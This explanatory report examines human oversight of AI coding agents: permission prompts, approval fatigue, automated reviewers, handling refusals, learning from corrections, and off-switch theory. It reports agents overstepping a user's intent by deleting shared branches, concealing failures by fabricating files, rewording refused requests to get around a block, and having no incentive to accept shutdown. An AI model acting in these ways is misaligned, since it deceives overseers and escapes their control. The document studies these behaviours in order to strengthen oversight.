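| Uber, Tempe | Alert came too late | The driver was not watching | 5.6 seconds from detection; 0.2 from the alert | One safety driver instead of two; no formal safety plan |
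| Boeing 737 MAX | No indication that MCAS was responsible | Hard to identify the fault and to turn the wheel | Minutes, with repeated nose-down commands | Poor communication; wrong assumptions about pilots |
| Ford, San Antonio | No warning of the stopped car; brief glances reset the distraction timer | The driver was looking at the navigation screen | About 12 seconds with the car in view | No federal standard for driver monitoring |
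| Waymo, Austin | The assistant gave the car a wrong answer | The car acted on it without an effective check | No emergency, since the car had stopped | Still under investigation |

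## How AI agents ask for approval and respond to refusal

The remote assistant in Austin had to answer one question, but people who supervise AI agents on their computers may have to decide dozens or hundreds of times a day whether to let an agent run a command, change a file or send a message. The operator is usually also the user, so the person who has to catch the agent's mistakes also wants the task finished.

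### From plan to permission prompt

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's log of AI agent incidents. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code. Some were on the user's own computer, and others were on a server she shared with colleagues.

The agent's language model first plans to list the branches, pick out the old ones and delete them. It then proposes a tool action, which is an exact command for other software to carry out. The model only produces text, so the program around it has to run the command. Before doing so, this program can show the user the command, often with a summary that the agent wrote, and wait for a decision. If the user approves, the program runs the command and returns the result to the model, which chooses its next step. If the user refuses, the model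 receives the refusal instead and has to replan.

In the case Anthropic describes, the agent tried to delete every branch matching a pattern from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the branches on her own computer. Because the deletion could not be undone, a permission prompt would have been her last chance to notice any mismatch.

An agent's pause for approval is dependable only if the surrounding program enforces it. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that telling an agent in the chat to confirm before acting does not create an enforced limit.

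Even when an agent is forced to pause for approval, the user may learn very little about what they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 problem reports in that study. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

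### Where to put the decision

| Design | When the operator decides | What happens if she does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | Before each action | The agent waits | Many prompts, mostly about harmless actions |
| Approve risky steps | Before actions that are irreversible or could do serious harm | Routine actions go ahead and risky ones wait | Someone has to judge the risk correctly |
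| Approve a plan or set rules | Before the work starts | The agent waits, then acts within the plan or rules | The plan may not fit what happens later |
| Monitor and interrupt | While the agent works | The agent continues | The harm may be done before she notices |

Approving every step soon becomes tiresome. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

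Many products therefore put the agent in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can act freely, and ask the user only when it needs to go outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84 per cent. A sandbox protects the user only if somebody has set its limits correctly. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar rule for the company's coding agent, Codex, which runs everyday actions freely but stops for review before higher-risk ones.

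The reviewer can also be an AI agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one, separate from Codex, that decides whether Codex may cross the sandbox boundary. By OpenAI's own count, sessions with this reviewer stop for a person about 200 times less often. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that users' only alternative to constant prompts is often an automated reviewer over which they have little or no control.

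Approving a plan lets the operator correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. But a plan such as "delete old branches" might not specify which branches the agent will choose. Checking the work halfway can catch a wrong choice. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when an early error may mean starting again.

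### When people write their own rules

Yan compared three designs with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

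One group decided on every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an automated reviewer had flagged, including all seven excessive ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Measure | Every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
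|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

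Assignment in this comparison was not fully random because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone. The difference between that group and the automated-reviewer group was also not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. In addition, people may welcome an action outside the task. All 31 people in the rules group who received a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm a flight approved the call. Still, the rules group saw fewer prompts than people who decided on everything and was no more careful with them.

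### How often users approve, bypass and interrupt

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. An earlier Anthropic post reported an approval rate of 93 per cent. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect operator would also approve 97 per cent of commands if only 3 per cent were bad.

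To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when they appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed.

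Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default on several plans from 14 August 2026. The experiment is strong evidence that an approval prompt does not necessarily work as a check. It is weaker evidence about how experts treat their own most important systems, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer whose company's database is at risk. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, the automated reviewer missed 17 per cent, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

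Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which give instructions directly to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

As people gain experience with an agent, they seem to shift from approving its actions toward monitoring them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic analysis in which new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent after about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5 to 9 per cent of work steps. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. However, people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more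 from the start.

Practitioners describe their own oversight somewhat more favourably. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. 69.2 per cent said they sometimes interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent while it was working.

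### How oversight can weaken the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents wear down the abilities people need to oversee them, and that "oversight degrades the overseer".

They argue that the operator has to pursue her own goal while checking whether each of the agent's actions is correct, safe and part of a sensible plan. The agent produces more plans, commands and reasoning than she can read, so she takes shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. The agent also does the work that would have kept her skills in practice, which makes its later mistakes harder for her to recognise.

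Mitchell and colleagues want developers to make people think at important moments. An agent could ask the operator to record her own view before it shows a recommendation or, before she approves a risky action, ask what evidence would change her mind. It could also present related changes together and leave properties that need no judgement to automatic checks. Employers could provide breaks, rotate reviewers and have them regularly do the work without AI. They should also avoid choosing approvers who benefit when the agent's output is approved.

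Another proposal is to plant known errors and see whether the operator catches them, as Anthropic did with its testers. An operator who misses one could be given a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues accept that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, an operator whose employer counts refusals might refuse harmless actions to look careful.

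One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a document to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise an action within a plan that is still unfolding. A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but add that explanations can be wrong and that a better interface does not relieve the exhaustion of a long session.

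This position paper does not test the remedies. The evidence that overseeing agents causes lasting loss of skill is still thin, since much of it comes from older kinds of automation, early studies and people's own reports. Some remedies may also work less well than hoped. For example, recording a first judgement did not help the doctors in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment with a failing AI. The case for changing how agents use people's attention is stronger, because Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands within a single session.

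### Fewer prompts in better places

A simulation in Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, illustrates how asking more often can make a system less safe. It assumes that the operator's reliability, $r$, depends on how many requests she has already reviewed, $\ell$:

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\; \ell - C)\bigr)$$

$C$ is her capacity, the number of requests she can review before her attention declines. If $C$ is 25, her reliability is 100 per cent for the first 25 requests, then falls to 60 per cent after 45 and 20 per cent after 65. Turan applied this model to 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge.

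| Operator's capacity | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that the benefit of asking less follows from the assumption that people tire in this way. Anthropic's testers did catch fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, but they caught only 17 per cent even at the start, when the model assumes perfect attention. Reducing the number of prompts is therefore unlikely to be enough, and the remaining prompts also have to give people a reason to look closely.

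Reversibility is a good basis for deciding which actions need review. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review, because the user can undo the edits. Shell commands and actions outside the project go to an automated reviewer. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should say whether the user can undo an action and how, since deleting a file with a backup is much less serious than deleting the only copy.

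The right number of prompts also depends on what else the operator is doing. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) considers a submarine technician who watches for cyberattacks on nearly a thousand networked devices while helping to track other vessels. The alerts mix signs of malicious software with notices of outdated printer firmware. Some concern faults that the crew cannot fix at sea, and others never clear because they come from the way the system was installed, so the technician learns to ignore the display.

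The proposed system would estimate the technician's workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth, recent manoeuvres and the number of vessels nearby. When the workload was heavy, it would hold back low-value alerts and show only the riskiest step in an AI's reasoning. It would estimate exposure to attack separately, mainly from whether outside communications were active, and lower the threshold for alerts when exposure was high. If communications allowed, it could send a doubtful case to specialists ashore.

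The danger is that a missed intrusion may do the most harm when the crew is busy. Conklin and colleagues therefore propose logging everything the system hides and sometimes requiring a person to review routine cases. They describe their central claim, that environmental data can predict how well people review, as a hypothesis. A coding agent would have less information for making such a prediction. For example, one person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described reading nothing when a delivery was due in three hours, and the agent may not know about the deadline.

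### Evidence from outside the agent's summary

An approver who sees only the agent's summary is relying on the system she is supposed to check. Suppose a coding agent writes, "I will remove unused branches." If it has misunderstood which branches are in use, its summary will repeat the mistake. A list taken directly from the server, with each branch's author and the date of its last change, could show that a colleague edited one of them yesterday.

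Summaries can also mislead for reasons other than honest misunderstanding. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files or using substitute sources. They also cite research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62.6 per cent of practitioners had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed.

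Anthropic applies this principle to its automated reviewer by removing the agent's messages, so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the exact commands. Including the agent's messages and the results of its tools made the reviewer worse at catching actions that overstepped. Without them, however, the reviewer cannot always determine where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job it is trying to cancel.

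Human approvers should probably still see at least some of the agent's reasons. In the first of Wright and colleagues' convoy experiments, seeing them helped people reject wrong recommendations, but the participants also had separate information to check the reasons against. A permission prompt could similarly show the agent's reason beside a list of affected files, the destination of any data and a way to undo the action. Software that the agent does not control would produce those last three items.

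### What a refusal should change

After a refusal, the agent has to work out what the operator rejected. If she refuses to let it delete branches on the shared server, she might object to deleting one particular branch, to touching the server, or to deleting anything. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing a single action or a whole approach. For example, "do not read my password file" is narrower than "do not attempt anything that needs my password".

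Until the operator clarifies her refusal, the agent should stop and interpret it as broadly as she might reasonably have meant it. The agent can then offer an alternative that avoids the effect she refused, such as a list of branches for her to choose from herself. Asking to "tidy the repository" with a command that deletes the same branches repeats the refused request in different words.

Repeated requests are dangerous because the operator has to be careful every time, while the agent needs only one approval. If she has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly approving a bad action each time, the chance that she approves it at least once in three independent requests is

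$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$$

Fatigue could make an operator more likely to approve a request she has already refused. The program that runs the agent should therefore record the effect she refused to allow and check later actions against it, however the agent phrases them. The agent may still report new evidence, such as that a server will run out of space tonight, but only the operator should be able to lift the refusal.

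When the automated reviewer in Anthropic's system blocks an action, the agent is instructed to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and a person takes over. The reviewer also evaluates what a command would do, including the contents of any script the agent has just written. The limit is a useful backstop, but until the agent reaches it, following the intent of a refusal depends partly on the agent.

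An agent can continue working after a refusal without disobeying it. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. In other real cases, agents have clearly exceeded limits that people set. An agent that replans should explain how its new plan avoids what the operator refused and give evidence the operator can check.

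### When corrections become training data

A refusal can also affect later sessions if developers use it to train the system. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), a person watches a learning agent and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict the person's rating of each action $a$ in a situation $s$, written $\hat H(s,a)$, and chooses the action with the highest prediction:

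$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a')$$

People take time to react, so their feedback reaches an agent late. If the agent takes five actions a second and a person needs 0.6 seconds to react, their disapproval comes three actions after the mistake. If the agent attributed the disapproval to its latest action, it would learn to avoid something harmless. TAMER can instead divide each signal among several recent actions, according to how likely each was to have prompted it.

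HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues described in 2019, learns from demonstrations instead of ratings. An expert watches a car drive itself, takes the wheel when she thinks it is getting into danger, and drives until it is safe again. The system adds only what she did while in control to its examples, then retrains. This teaches the car how to recover from its own mistakes, which might never appear in recordings of good driving.

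In *MILE* (2025), Korkmaz and Bıyık model when a person is likely to intervene, so that a robot can learn from both interventions and their absence. They tested the method in simulations, on a real robot and with human participants. It can learn from only a few interventions, but it depends on a realistic model of when people intervene.

Reading silence as approval can teach an agent very little or the wrong thing. Suppose one command in ten is bad and the operator never objects to a good one. If she catches 90 per cent of the bad ones, a command that passes without objection has only a 1.1 per cent chance of being bad. If she catches 13.6 per cent, like Anthropic's testers, the chance is

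$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.864}{0.1 \times 0.864 + 0.9} \approx 8.8\%$$

Her silence has barely reduced the original 10 per cent. A system that records every such command as a success will learn from many bad examples.

Inconsistent corrections can teach an agent the wrong rule. If an operator refuses deletions in the morning but approves them later, when she is tired, the agent could learn that deletions are acceptable late in the day. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a possible feedback loop in which careless approvals reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, and those summaries make the next approval more careless. They have not measured this effect in a deployed agent.

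Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since people may approve because they are tired or facing a deadline. The warning applies to tools such as Hedwig, which uses developers' decisions to learn when a coding agent should ask for more input. Designers of such tools could give more weight to decisions where the operator opened the evidence, and leave unexplained silence out of the training data.

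### Whether an agent has reason to accept a stop command

Stop commands can also distort what an agent learns. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong imagine a robot that can sort boxes indoors or get a larger reward for fetching boxes from outside. If it rains while the robot is outside, people switch it off and carry it in. Because going out often leads to an interruption, the robot may learn to stay indoors, even though its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

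Suppose fetching is worth 10, sorting is worth 8, and an interrupted trip is worth 2. If people interrupt half the trips, going outside is worth 6 on average, so the robot prefers to sort. A learning method called Sarsa would reach this conclusion because it updates its estimates using the action that actually comes next, even when a person forces it. Q-learning uses the best action available:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\bigl[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

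$Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning and $\gamma$ sets the weight of later rewards. Fetching is still the best action outside, so Q-learning's estimate of the trip's value stays at 10 if we ignore any discount for delay.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not stop it from eventually learning the behaviour that would be best without them. They proved that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions and that a modified Sarsa can have it too. The agent must explore every relevant situation often enough, and the guarantee concerns what it learns in the long run. A robot that ignores future interruptions has no reason to disable the stop button to avoid them, nor any reason to protect it. The proofs do not cover today's language-model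 agents, which are trained very differently.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask when an agent would want to leave the button working. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person who can allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot wants what the person wants but is unsure how much the action is worth to her, $U$. Being switched off is worth zero. If she knows $U$ and decides rationally, waiting is at least as good as the robot's best choice by itself:

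$$E[\max(U,0)] \geq \max(E[U],0)$$

Suppose an action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. If the robot waits for approval, a perfect operator allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 7 on average. The robot benefits from her power to stop it because her decision gives it information it lacks.

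That benefit disappears if the robot is certain of the action's value or if the operator's decision gives it no information. If the operator approves 97 per cent of actions whether they are good or bad, waiting is worth 0.97, slightly less than acting at once. If the operator approves every good action but stops only 13.6 per cent of bad ones, waiting is worth about 1.8, though a small penalty for the delay could cancel the advantage. Careless approval therefore weakens both the check and the robot's incentive to wait for it.

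The model also assumes that the robot aims at what the person wants and has sound beliefs about what that might be. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Carey showed that programming errors in those beliefs can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. Developers have no guarantee that a language-model agent meets these assumptions, so the program that runs the agent's tools should enforce stop commands whether or not the agent has a reason to accept them.
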